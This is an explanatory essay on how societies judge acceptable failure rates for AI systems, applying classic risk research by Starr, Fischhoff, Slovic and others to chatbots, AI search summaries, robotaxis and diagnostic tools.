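# How much failure from AI systems societies will accept, and why

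## What it means for a failure rate to be acceptable

An acceptable risk is one that people judge not worth reducing further, given what that would take. Engineers, psychologists and regulators have worked on the idea since the late 1960s, at first mostly for nuclear power, chemicals and transport. It applies to artificial intelligence because every AI system in use sometimes fails, such as when a chatbot states a wrong dose or a self-driving car brakes too late, and no developer can eliminate these failures. So a society decides how often is too often, either openly, when a regulator sets a limit, or by default, when people carry on without one.

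Most people would call a system safe if it failed once in a million uses. If people used it a billion times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. Someone who used it 1,000 times a year would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it fail that year.

These figures are illustrative, but the volumes are realistic. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users for mid-2025, or roughly 1,300 messages per user per year. Exposure also grows as people keep using a system. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. For the person in the example, that increase would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 670, even with no change in the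 system.

### Failure, harm and risk

A failure rate is how often a system produces a defined bad outcome per unit of use, such as per trip, per diagnosis or per hour. The rate depends on what counts as a failure. For example, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, for the New York Times on 4,326 searches, using a standard set of factual questions, SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with its successor, Gemini 3. If a failure is a wrong answer, the failure rate fell from 15% to 9%.

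But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. If wrong and unverifiable answers both count as failures, the failure rate rose from about 46% to about 60%. Google says the study has "serious holes", and TechSpot points out that Oumi relied on AI tools for the grading, which may introduce errors. The exact percentages may well be off, but on these numbers, whether the upgrade made the product more reliable depends on what counts as a failure.

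Failure is also different from harm. A chatbot can tell a nurse the wrong dose and the nurse can catch the error, and a system can do damage while working as its makers intended. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, covers both cases. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and it classes near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. The harms it lists are injury and ill health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It also notes that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

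Safety engineers have traditionally used a narrower definition of harm, limited to physical damage. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, notes that the field has since added psychological and environmental harm, and that people disagree about whether discrimination or misinformation belongs under "safety". The choice of definition changes the estimated rate of harm. If one failure in a hundred hurts somebody, the illustrative system harms 10 people a day rather than 1,000, and the regular user's yearly chance of harm is 1 in 100,000.

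*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. One of the two ways regulators usually look at risk is individual risk, the yearly chance that a given exposed person suffers harm or dies. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, asks assessors to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk rather than the average person (HSE, 2025). If a chatbot fails once in a million messages, such a person might be someone who sends 10,000 messages a year and so has about a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a failure in that year.

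Societal risk is the chance of events that harm many people at once, which is different from the total number of failures. Suppose two systems are each used a billion times a day and fail, on average, once in a million uses. The first fails 1,000 times every day. The second runs without a fault for 999 days, then fails a million times on the thousandth after a bad update. Users of both systems face the same individual risk on average, but only the second carries a large societal risk. HSE cites the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed some 30 people and led to a public inquiry, as an accident that arouses this kind of concern.

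### Four things that "acceptable" can mean

When someone calls a failure rate acceptable, they may mean that people say in surveys that they accept it, that people tolerate it in practice, that the law permits it, or that it is ethically justified. A failure rate can be acceptable in one of these senses but not in another.

Surveys tend to produce strict answers. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, interviewers in South Korea and China asked people to rate risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". A fitted curve then gave the level of risk that half the respondents would accept. For Koreans, it was 10 deaths a year per million people with human drivers and 2.2 per million with self-driving cars. The actual figure on Korean roads was 85 per million. A self-driving fleet that cut Korean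 road deaths to a quarter of that rate would save thousands of lives, but its death rate would still be about ten times what half the respondents would accept from self-driving cars.

Yet Koreans keep driving, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people put up with more risk than they say is acceptable because they want the benefits of driving. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explicitly makes the same distinction between "tolerable" and "acceptable". It uses "tolerable" to refer to society's willingness to live with a risk for the sake of certain benefits, in the confidence that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled.

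Much everyday AI use falls short even of that. Google warns under its AI Overviews that they may include mistakes, and people read them anyway. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a reporter who covers AI for a living admits to often using the feature "without a second thought". People tolerate the errors in practice, but it would be a stretch to say they have judged one wrong answer in ten to be good enough.

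Legal permission is different again, partly because the law often gives no number. For high-risk systems, Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", as quoted by Koessler and colleagues. This wording doesn't specify a level of risk or who should judge it. On its face, the maker of a diagnostic program could meet the requirement with an error rate that patients would refuse if asked. A system can also be legal because no rule sets a safety level for it. When Liu and colleagues wrote, they knew of no transport law or regulation that specified how safe a self-driving car had to be.

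A risk that a majority accepts and the law allows may still be ethically unjustified, because a minority may bear the harm. In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only "if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society". Suppose a diagnostic program beats a hospital's doctors overall but does worse on rare diseases, a weakness that Habli singles out. The program fails Fischhoff's test however many lives it saves in total, because patients with rare diseases are worse off. A utilitarian would call that perverse. Read strictly, the test would also stop many useful technologies, though Fischhoff allows for modest compromises and for other kinds of benefits that make up for a risk. Still, the test draws attention to who bears the failures, which an average failure rate does not show.

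### Four ways of finding the level

Researchers have proposed several methods for working out how much risk is acceptable, and each has a serious weakness.

*Revealed preference* is a method of inferring what failure rate is acceptable from the risks a society already runs. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed it in 1969. He assumed that society had already struck roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of its existing technologies, so a new one is acceptable if it is no riskier than old ones with similar benefits. This assumption is the method's weak point, because people may run a risk only because they have never heard of it or have no alternative.

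*Expressed preference* means asking people which risks they find acceptable. Fischhoff and colleagues founded this line of work in 1978 with *How safe is safe enough?*, in which 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally found current risks too high. However, people's answers may not match their behaviour, as the Korean figures show, and informed answers require long interviews, which can't be held with everyone about every risk.

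*Cost-benefit analysis* adds up a technology's benefits to society and subtracts its costs, including the harm it does. A positive total can hide the fact that some people end up much worse off. Fischhoff traces this to a principle common in such analyses, which requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers, not that they do. Analysts also lack most of the data they need for a new technology. Fischhoff later warned, in remarks reported in *Improving risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), that unwise analysis can "bias and obscure" the choices it is supposed to guide.

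*Comparison with an existing standard* means using a limit from elsewhere, such as a rule from another industry or the record of human professionals. This is quick, but the limit was at best right for a different mix of benefits and alternatives. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the standards that various institutions used and found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff argues that a reasonable society should not want one.

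### Per mile, per trip or per person

A failure rate needs a denominator, whichever method produces it, and the choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion about what is acceptable. The example below uses illustrative figures for two imaginary self-driving taxi services, one for short city trips and one for long motorway journeys.

| | City service | Motorway service |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million miles | 1 | 0.5 |
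| Length of a trip | 2 miles | 40 miles |
| Failures per million trips | 2 | 20 |
| Trips per rider per year | 500 | 20 |
| Rider's yearly chance of a failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The motorway service is twice as safe per mile and also safer per rider per year, but it is ten times as dangerous per trip. The right figure depends on the decision. A rider choosing how to make a particular journey should compare the options for that journey, while a regulator who cares about individual risk needs the yearly figure.

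Industries express acceptable failure rates in different units. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Neither limit caps total deaths, since more flying or more plants means more expected deaths at the same rate. A limit per use of an AI system wouldn't cap total failures either. At one failure in a billion uses, a system used a billion times a day would fail about once a day.

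Totals can also rest on an uncertain count of how many AI answers are given. From Oumi's test, TechSpot derived more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which matches a 10% error rate applied to all of Google's roughly 5 trillion yearly searches. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, that implies an AI summary on only about half of all searches. The two totals therefore differ by a factor of two, though both come from one test of one product. Neither is much use to an individual reader, for whom the relevant figure is still about one wrong answer in ten.

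The denominator does not always matter, though. In the Chinese survey, Liu and colleagues expressed road risk both per head of population and per kilometre driven, and the gap between self-driving and human-driven cars was about the same on both measures.

### Compared with what

Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. Fischhoff uses driving to illustrate that people choose between courses of action rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. The same driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, but on another night delay the trip home until well after the bars have closed because waiting is little trouble.

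Suppose a program that reads medical scans misses 5 tumours in 100. It would be a large improvement in a district with no radiologist, where scans would otherwise go unread, and a modest one where the local radiologists miss 7 in 100. If a rival program misses 3, a hospital that installs the first program accepts two avoidable misses in every 100 tumours.

Often nobody has measured how well people would do without the AI system. Oumi's test did not cover whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results, which The Decoder notes are not automatically correct either. Without that figure, we can't tell whether summaries with a 9% error rate leave people better or worse informed than ordinary search would. Human performance can also be a misleading benchmark. Habli objects to using clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, as the main benchmark for clinical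 AI because it may not suit new or unforeseen situations.

The best available system is the most demanding of the three comparators, and it rises as models improve. In October, Google's best model was Gemini 2, which scored 85%. By February, Google had a newer model that scored 91%, so a system still scoring 85% would have given six more wrong answers per hundred.

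## Voluntary and imposed exposure

Someone who chose to use an AI system may accept a failure rate that a bystander would not, because the bystander did not choose the risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the 1969 paper that introduced revealed preference to the study of risk, Starr argued that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk when they choose it. The evidence for this well-known figure is poor, and it is also hard to define what makes an exposure voluntary.

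### Starr's three results

Starr worked from American accident statistics and made two assumptions, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes. One was that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths that technologies cause. The other was that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future.

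Starr called an activity involuntary if a controlling body, such as a government agency, set the options and the criteria for judging them, rather than the people who bore the risk. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. Benefit was harder to measure. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and smoking, he used what the average participant spent on the activity in a year. For involuntary ones, he used the activity's contribution to a person's yearly income. For example, he put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of American output per person, by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it.

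Starr plotted risk against benefit and found that voluntary activities were about 1,000 times as risky as involuntary ones for similar benefits. He took this to mean that the public will accept that much more risk when exposure is voluntary. Within each group, risk appeared to rise with roughly the cube of benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Miners' accident rates seemed to rise with their wages in the same way.

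Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. If disease kills 1% of a population each year, it causes about one death per million hours of life. The risk of driving had fallen to slightly below the disease level by the time nearly everyone travelled by car, and Starr thought this probably reflected a real judgment by society about what was acceptable.

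The thousandfold gap is measured per hour of exposure, and imposed exposure often lasts all day. Suppose hunting kills one person per million hours, and a power station kills its neighbours at a thousandth of that rate. Someone who hunts for 100 hours a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that way each year. Someone who spends all 8,760 hours of the year beside the power station has about a 1 in 114,000 chance of being killed by it. The hunter's annual risk is therefore about 11 times higher, rather than 1,000 times.

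Starr was more cautious about his analysis than many of the people who cited him. In 1970 he wrote a letter of complaint to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had discussed the paper in a newspaper column. Starr said that he had not tried to set or advocate any criteria of social value, that his analysis was approximate and exploratory, and that a fuller study should count other social costs besides deaths. Five years later, Otway and Cohen still found writers treating his curves as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

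### Refitting the curves

Otway and Cohen, who worked on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the research institute IIASA, used a computer to find the best-fitting curves for Starr's data. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore go with about 3.5 times the voluntary risk and 64 times the involuntary risk, instead of eight times for both, as in Starr's analysis.

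Neither exponent is very reliable, as Otway and Cohen warn, because there are so few points that moving one changes the curve a great deal. Starr had only four involuntary points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen left it out, so the sixth-power relation is based on three points.

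The refit also undermines the factor of 1,000, because the two lines now have different slopes and cross. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, lines that are 1,000 times apart at one level of benefit meet at about five times that benefit. Beyond that point, on the refit, people would accept more risk when it is imposed on them than when they choose it. That is hard to believe, and Otway and Cohen call any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative.

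The positions of the points are also uncertain. Otway and Cohen tried valuing electricity by the utility industry's output and got at most about $100 per person, a tenth of Starr's figure. They don't claim their figure is correct, but if acceptable risk rose with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit would change acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

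Starr's cubic relation for miners depends on treating the whole wage as payment for danger. Miners would earn something even if mining were safe, so Otway and Cohen subtracted basic pay of about $2 an hour and found that accident rates rose roughly in proportion to the rest. The subtraction makes a large difference. Miners paid $4 an hour would earn a third more in total than miners paid $3, but twice as much above the $2 base. If their accident rate were also twice as high, accidents would be proportional to the extra pay but would appear to rise with total pay to the power of about 2.4.

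This correction is rough too. Otway and Cohen cite guides to wage-setting in which danger accounts for at most 10% of pay. That is 40 cents for a miner earning $4 an hour, but their subtraction leaves $2. Econlib's *Job Safety* puts the premium for risking injury at about 5% of all US wages, though that average includes people in safe jobs. So most of the $2 probably pays for something other than danger. Larger coal mines, for instance, generally paid more than small ones even though they had fewer accidents. When the researchers Connolly and Mazur added other kinds of mining and data from various states, they concluded that the figures did not justify any general relation.

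On the disease yardstick, Otway and Cohen point out that rising incomes could explain why so many people took up driving, regardless of the death rate. Participation in car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation.

The evidence supports the direction of Starr's effect better than its size. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding a risk are important to whether people accept it. The League of Women Voters members in the 1978 study would also tolerate more risk for a given benefit if the risk was voluntary.

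But Starr's data are weak evidence even for the direction of the effect, because the people who bore the involuntary risks didn't decide how large those risks were. In his letter to Lederberg, he noted that the need to protect a large capital investment may often limit risk more strictly than social acceptability does. If so, power stations may be safe mainly because their owners don't want to lose them, and their low death rate is poor evidence of how much risk the neighbours would have accepted.

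### What makes an exposure voluntary

Starr classed driving and commercial flying as involuntary. He argued that the car had begun as a voluntary sport but had become an essential means of transport. *Table 8*, a list of common risks from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, classes driving and transcontinental flights as voluntary. If Starr had done the same, electric power would have been his only usable data point for involuntary risks, and he could not have fitted a line to it.

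Both ways of sorting are reasonable, because "voluntary" combines at least five things: knowing about the risk, having an alternative, being able to leave, controlling what happens, and receiving the benefit. A commuter who lives far from any bus route controls the car but has no alternative to driving. An airline passenger may have several other ways to travel, but has no control once on board. The ISIS table lists smoking as voluntary and sharing a room with a smoker as involuntary. The smoker and the roommate may both know that the smoke is harmful and both be free to leave, but only the smoker controls the cigarette and enjoys it.

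Knowledge of the risk and an affordable alternative matter most when inferring what risks people accept from their choices. Suppose that, compared with an ordinary taxi, a robotaxi ride costs $2 less but carries an extra 1 in 10 million chance of death. A rider who knows this and takes the robotaxi values avoiding the extra risk at less than $2, or less than $20 million per death avoided. If the ordinary taxi costs $40 more, we can infer only that the figure is below $400 million, which is true of almost everyone and so tells us very little. If the rider has never heard of the extra risk, we can infer nothing from the choice about how they value avoiding it.

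One criticism of Starr's approach is that people object more to imposed risks because they can't control them or find them unfair, not because the risks are involuntary. Skiers can choose an easier slope, and they get the enjoyment as well as the risk. A power station's neighbours can't make the plant safer, and most of the electricity goes to other people. Starr's data can't separate these explanations. Simple survey ratings can't either, because people tend to rate the same hazards as involuntary, uncontrollable and poorly understood.

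Control can't be the whole explanation, because people willingly board aeroplanes they can't fly. Fairness explains more. If the power company gave its neighbours free electricity, many of them would probably object less, even though they would be no more able to leave. But most people would think a surgeon had done something seriously wrong by performing a useful operation without asking the patient. Unfairness can't explain this, because the patient gets all the benefit, and neither can lack of control, because an unconscious patient has none even after consenting. Consent therefore seems to matter in its own right, even if control and fairness account for a good part of the difference between skiing and power stations.

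### Five people exposed to AI

The table below applies the five parts of voluntariness to people an AI system might harm. The entries describe typical situations, and details would vary from place to place.

| | Knows of the risk | Has an alternative | Can leave | Has control | Gets the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi passenger | Roughly | Usually | After the trip | Very little | Yes |
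| Pedestrian beside the robotaxi | Perhaps | No | No | A little | Indirectly, if at all |
| Chatbot user | Roughly | Usually | Yes | Can check answers | Yes |
| Patient triaged by software without being told | No | Not knowingly | No | No | Perhaps |
| Employee required to use a tool | Usually | Another job | At a high cost | Depends on the employer | Partly, through wages |

Starr sorted activities into voluntary and involuntary, but the risk of a robotaxi ride is voluntary for the passenger and imposed on the pedestrian. A brake failure endangers both, so a regulator can't allow 1,000 times as many brake failures because the passenger chose to ride. If the pedestrian's lack of choice calls for a stricter limit, the car has to meet that limit.

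A strict limit could also leave pedestrians worse off. Suppose human drivers kill 10 pedestrians per billion miles and robotaxis kill 5. If a regulator allowed robotaxis only 1 death per billion miles because pedestrians never agreed to them, the limit would keep robotaxis off the road and leave pedestrians with the more dangerous human drivers. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, so their lack of consent is a reason to care about their safety but doesn't favour human drivers over robotaxis.

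The patient has the least choice of the five, but may still be better off if the software spots urgent cases sooner than a busy nurse would. Telling patients about the software would inform them without giving them much choice. Someone who arrives by ambulance can't compare hospitals, and others nearby may use the same program. To make the exposure meaningfully voluntary, the hospital would also have to offer an assessment by a person, without a much longer wait.

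Employees accept some physical dangers in exchange for higher pay. Econlib puts the extra pay that American workers receive for risking injury at about $245 billion a year, in 2004 dollars. But workers can bargain over a danger only if they know of it when they agree their pay, and an employer who brings in an AI tool later may not renegotiate. The wage also compensates only the worker, and not, for example, a claimant who is denied housing support because a caseworker had to follow a program that wrongly rejected the claim.

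Many of the people exposed to AI failures are in a position like the claimant's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that AI users and the general public are most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and bodies such as governments and regulators are most responsible for addressing them. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The survey did not measure consent directly, and the groups judged most vulnerable include users, who often have some choice.

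MIT notes that the same mismatch exists in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help make up for the public's lack of control, but the equivalents for AI are new or missing. A technology isn't ruled out just because people can't opt out of it, but somebody has to set the limit on their behalf. People carrying on with their lives isn't evidence that they agree with that limit.

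### What chatbot use reveals

Chatbot users look like a better case for revealed preference, since most of them could stop tomorrow. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reports about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, and the research firm Sacra cites an OpenAI product lead's figure of 1.2 billion in November. Chatbots are widely known to make mistakes, so this level of use could be taken as evidence that more than a billion people have accepted the failure rate.

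This is essentially Starr's method, and it works even less well for AI systems than it did for cars. Starr had accident records, but nobody counts the people who got a wrong answer about their taxes from an AI system, and many of them never find out.

His use of spending to measure benefit fails too. eWeek reports just over 50 million paying ChatGPT subscribers, or about one user in 18. Advertising helps pay for everyone else's access, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The other 17 users also benefit, but their spending doesn't show how much. By his measure, they would get no benefit from ChatGPT and should accept no risk from it.

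The growth in users, by a third in about eight months, is also hard to interpret, for the reason Otway and Cohen gave about driving and incomes. People may have joined because the errors had become rare enough for them, but also because the product was free, it could now do more, or their colleagues were using it. Otway and Cohen note that people often take risks for social reasons, such as prestige. People hardly choose to use some products at all. Google's AI Overviews, for example, appear above the search results whether or not the reader wants them.

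Even a deliberate choice shows only that people accept the risk they think they are running. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a user expects to catch nine out of ten errors. That user expects to be misled by one answer in 100. If the user catches only half the errors, the true figure is five in 100, five times the risk the user agreed to. Otway and Cohen made the same point about accident statistics, which record the level of a risk but not how people perceived it at the time.

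Still, a person who keeps using a chatbot to draft emails after noticing several of its mistakes evidently finds it better for that job than the alternatives. This is close to tolerating the risk in HSE's sense, but it is not the same as accepting the risk, because the user never turned down a more accurate chatbot at a reasonable price.

Accepting the risk of AI for one task doesn't mean accepting it for another. The same person may trust a chatbot with a recipe but not with the dose of a medicine, and a count of weekly users doesn't distinguish between these uses. It also doesn't separate informed adults from teenagers who confide in companion chatbots, and few people would say those teenagers have given informed consent.

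A company could get better evidence of how much error users accept by offering two versions of a chatbot, telling users how often each is wrong on questions like theirs, and making the more accurate one more expensive or slower. (Existing subscriptions are a poor substitute because people also pay for higher usage limits and extra features.) If most users understood the difference and kept the less accurate version, that would be fairly good evidence that they accept its failure rate for those questions. But it wouldn't show what failure rate is acceptable to a patient, client or pupil who is affected by the answer and had no say in the choice.

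## Dread and unfamiliarity

Starr thought people accept more risk mainly when they have chosen it. When psychologists asked people directly, they found that other traits of a hazard also mattered, above all how much dread it evokes. The 1978 League of Women Voters study, by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues, became the model for measuring these traits, an approach known as the psychometric method. It gives a good idea of which hazards will alarm people most, but regulators can't use it to determine how often an AI system may fail.

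### From thirty hazards to two factors

Participants look through a list of 30 activities and technologies, such as bicycles, surgery, pesticides and nuclear power. Some judge only the risks to society and others only the benefits. They rank the items, give the lowest a score of 10 and score the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 means they consider an item twice as risky as the least risky one. "Risk" means the risk of death to anyone affected, including, for electricity, the miners who dig the coal.

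Second, participants say whether each item's present risk is too high, acceptable (not worth reducing further), or lower than it needs to be. Those who answer "too risky" also say how many times safer the item would have to be to be acceptable. Dividing the perceived risk by this number gives an acceptable level on the same scale. For example, if cars score 50 for risk and people want them 7.9 times safer, the acceptable level is about 6.3.

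Third, participants rate every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or have a gut feeling of dread
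- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The last step is factor analysis, a statistical technique for summarizing overlapping measurements, such as the ratings of voluntariness, control and knowledge, with a smaller number of factors. The researchers average each hazard's ratings across participants and examine how the nine averages vary together across the 30 hazards. They then find the combination of traits that accounts for the most variation, and a second combination that accounts for the most of what remains. In 1978, these two factors accounted for 80% of the variation, so the researchers could place all 30 hazards on a two-dimensional map.

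Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the standard statement of the approach and argues that well-meant policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about risk. By then the factors were called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk covered hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, frightening and unfairly distributed. Unknown risk covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to do harm, and poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed.

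The labels "dread" and "unknown" fit the original 1978 data imperfectly. The dread rating loaded slightly more on the "unknown" factor (0.67) than on the "dread" factor (0.60), where a loading is roughly a trait's correlation with a factor. Lack of control loaded almost entirely on the unknown factor. The factor that researchers later called dread mainly reflected whether a mishap would kill.

### Why risk is more than a death toll

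*Rating the Risks*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared how experts and three groups of lay people ranked the riskiness of 30 items. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, members of a business club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' scores followed estimates of yearly deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores followed those estimates only moderately.

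Ignorance of the death toll explains only part of the gap. Lay people's answers come closer to the technical estimates when researchers ask for the number of deaths rather than the amount of risk, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. So lay people seem to include things other than deaths in "risk". Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but participants saw nuclear power as less voluntary, less familiar, more catastrophic and more dreadful.

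In data from 95 lay people, Slovic and colleagues found that a hazard's average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the chance that a mishap would be fatal, but close to zero with voluntariness and familiarity. This suggests that people don't find a technology especially risky just because it is new. Voluntariness may still affect how much risk people will accept, which is a separate matter from how risky a hazard seems.

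Slovic and colleagues also report that the higher a hazard scores on the dread factor, the more people want its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they want. If that held for AI, dread would help predict where the public will demand low failure rates, but the evidence since then is mixed.

### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, asked a new group the 1978 questions. They recruited 83 Americans in August 2013 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. The other 75 spent about 90 minutes on the task and earned $3 each.

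The 30 hazards fell in a similar order of perceived risk in both studies, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and two factors again explained most of the variation (84%). But the dread factor's share had grown from 21% to 37%, while the unknown factor's had shrunk from 59% to 47%. Lack of control had moved to the dread factor. Nuclear power, which was extreme on both factors in 1978, now ranked only tenth of 30 on the unknown factor but still had the highest dread rating. One case proves little, but it suggests that people may continue to dread a technology after they are used to it.

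People were also more content with existing risks. They called the present level acceptable in 66% of judgments, compared with 40% in 1978, and wanted more safety in 26%, compared with 50%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think a likely reason is that many of the activities had become safer. The difference may also come from the participants, since the League members surveyed in 1978 were unusually civic-minded.

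Cars were an exception. Their dread rating was below the average for the list, yet participants who judged risks first wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, and those who judged benefits first wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. Nuclear power had twice the dread rating of cars, but participants wanted it to be only about 2.5 times safer. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but on average participants wanted little or no change in it.

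In 2013, the hazards that seemed riskiest were not the ones people most wanted to make safer. The correlation between perceived risk and the improvement people demanded had fallen from about 0.7 in 1978 to about 0.2, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards. The two factors together explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk but only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk, and dread made no statistically significant contribution to explaining acceptable risk.

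This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer acceptable risk from dread, though the sample was too small to settle the matter. Only 33 people judged risks first, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that neither study is large enough for a proper numerical comparison with the other. The "times safer" answers look especially unreliable. Those 33 people wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer on average, using a geometric mean, which dampens extreme answers. If half of them had been satisfied with skiing as it is, the other half would have had to ask for it to be about 146 times safer on average. A few people probably gave very large numbers.

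The figure of 7.9 for cars is therefore not a safety target, but it fits the Korean survey, in which people also said they would accept far less road risk than they currently face.

### AI is not one hazard

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the Basel Risk Norms, the largest set of ratings that includes AI. It covers 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination and nuclear energy. About 1,500 people rated how risky the items were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine traits. Together, the traits predicted 82% of the variation in average perceived risk, so the method works well on a much wider range of hazards than the original 30.

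The norms have two drawbacks as a measurement of AI in particular. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting the ratings in October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT, so few of the raters can have had much experience with a capable chatbot. Participants also saw only a word or two for each risk. Someone who reads "artificial intelligence" might think of a film robot, a hiring program or a phone's voice assistant, and the average combines all of these.

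Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, avoided the second problem by describing 25 AI applications separately to 399 people in Britain and the United States. Each person rated about half of them for social risk and social value on five-point scales. The applications fell into six clusters that spanned more than two points on each scale.

The published ranking is hard to believe. Chatbots for political propaganda are rated the least risky application (1.67) and the most valuable (3.90). Medical tools such as diagnostics are the riskiest group, and automatic translation is in a riskier group than profiling users for advertising. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that people may not understand what propaganda chatbots can do. A simpler explanation is that the risk and value scores were swapped, since exchanging them removes nearly every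 oddity, but that is only a guess. The spread between applications is the more useful finding here, and it is about the same either way. The study didn't measure dread or the other eight traits.

The table below goes through the nine traits for four AI systems. The entries are rough judgments, not survey results.

| | Spam filter | Diagnostic tool | Self-driving car | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
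| Voluntary | Mostly | Often not | For passengers, not pedestrians | Not for those in its path |
| Timing of harm | Hours or days | Often months or years | Immediate | Immediate |
| Known to those exposed | Fairly well | Poorly | Roughly | Poorly |
| Known to science | Well | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Control | Can check the junk folder | Can seek a second opinion | Very little | None |
| Newness | Old | Fairly new | New | New |
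| People harmed at once | One | Usually one | A few | Possibly many |
| Dread | None | Some | Some | Strong |
| Fatal if it fails | Almost never | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |

On the psychometric map, the spam filter belongs near bicycles and home appliances, and the autonomous weapon near where nuclear power was in 1978. The diagnostic tool and the self-driving car fall in between. The diagnostic tool is higher on unknown risk because a missed tumour does its harm slowly and out of sight. The self-driving car is probably higher on dread, since a crash is sudden, visible and beyond the passenger's control. Hardly anyone will find one mistake in 1,000 decisions equally acceptable from a spam filter and a weapon.

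A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed place in such a table, because its traits depend on what people use it for. Slovic and colleagues report that dividing one broad hazard, nuclear power, into waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents made little difference to the two factors. They left open whether the factors would also appear within a single category, such as different kinds of railway accident. The same question applies to a list made up only of AI systems.

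### The argument over averages

The Swedish risk researcher Lennart Sjöberg, the method's most persistent critic, argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers have measured dread badly and overestimated its influence. He discounts the many successful replications because nearly all of them used the same method, which he considers misleading. Fox-Glassman and Weber's study can't answer this objection because they copied the original as closely as they could.

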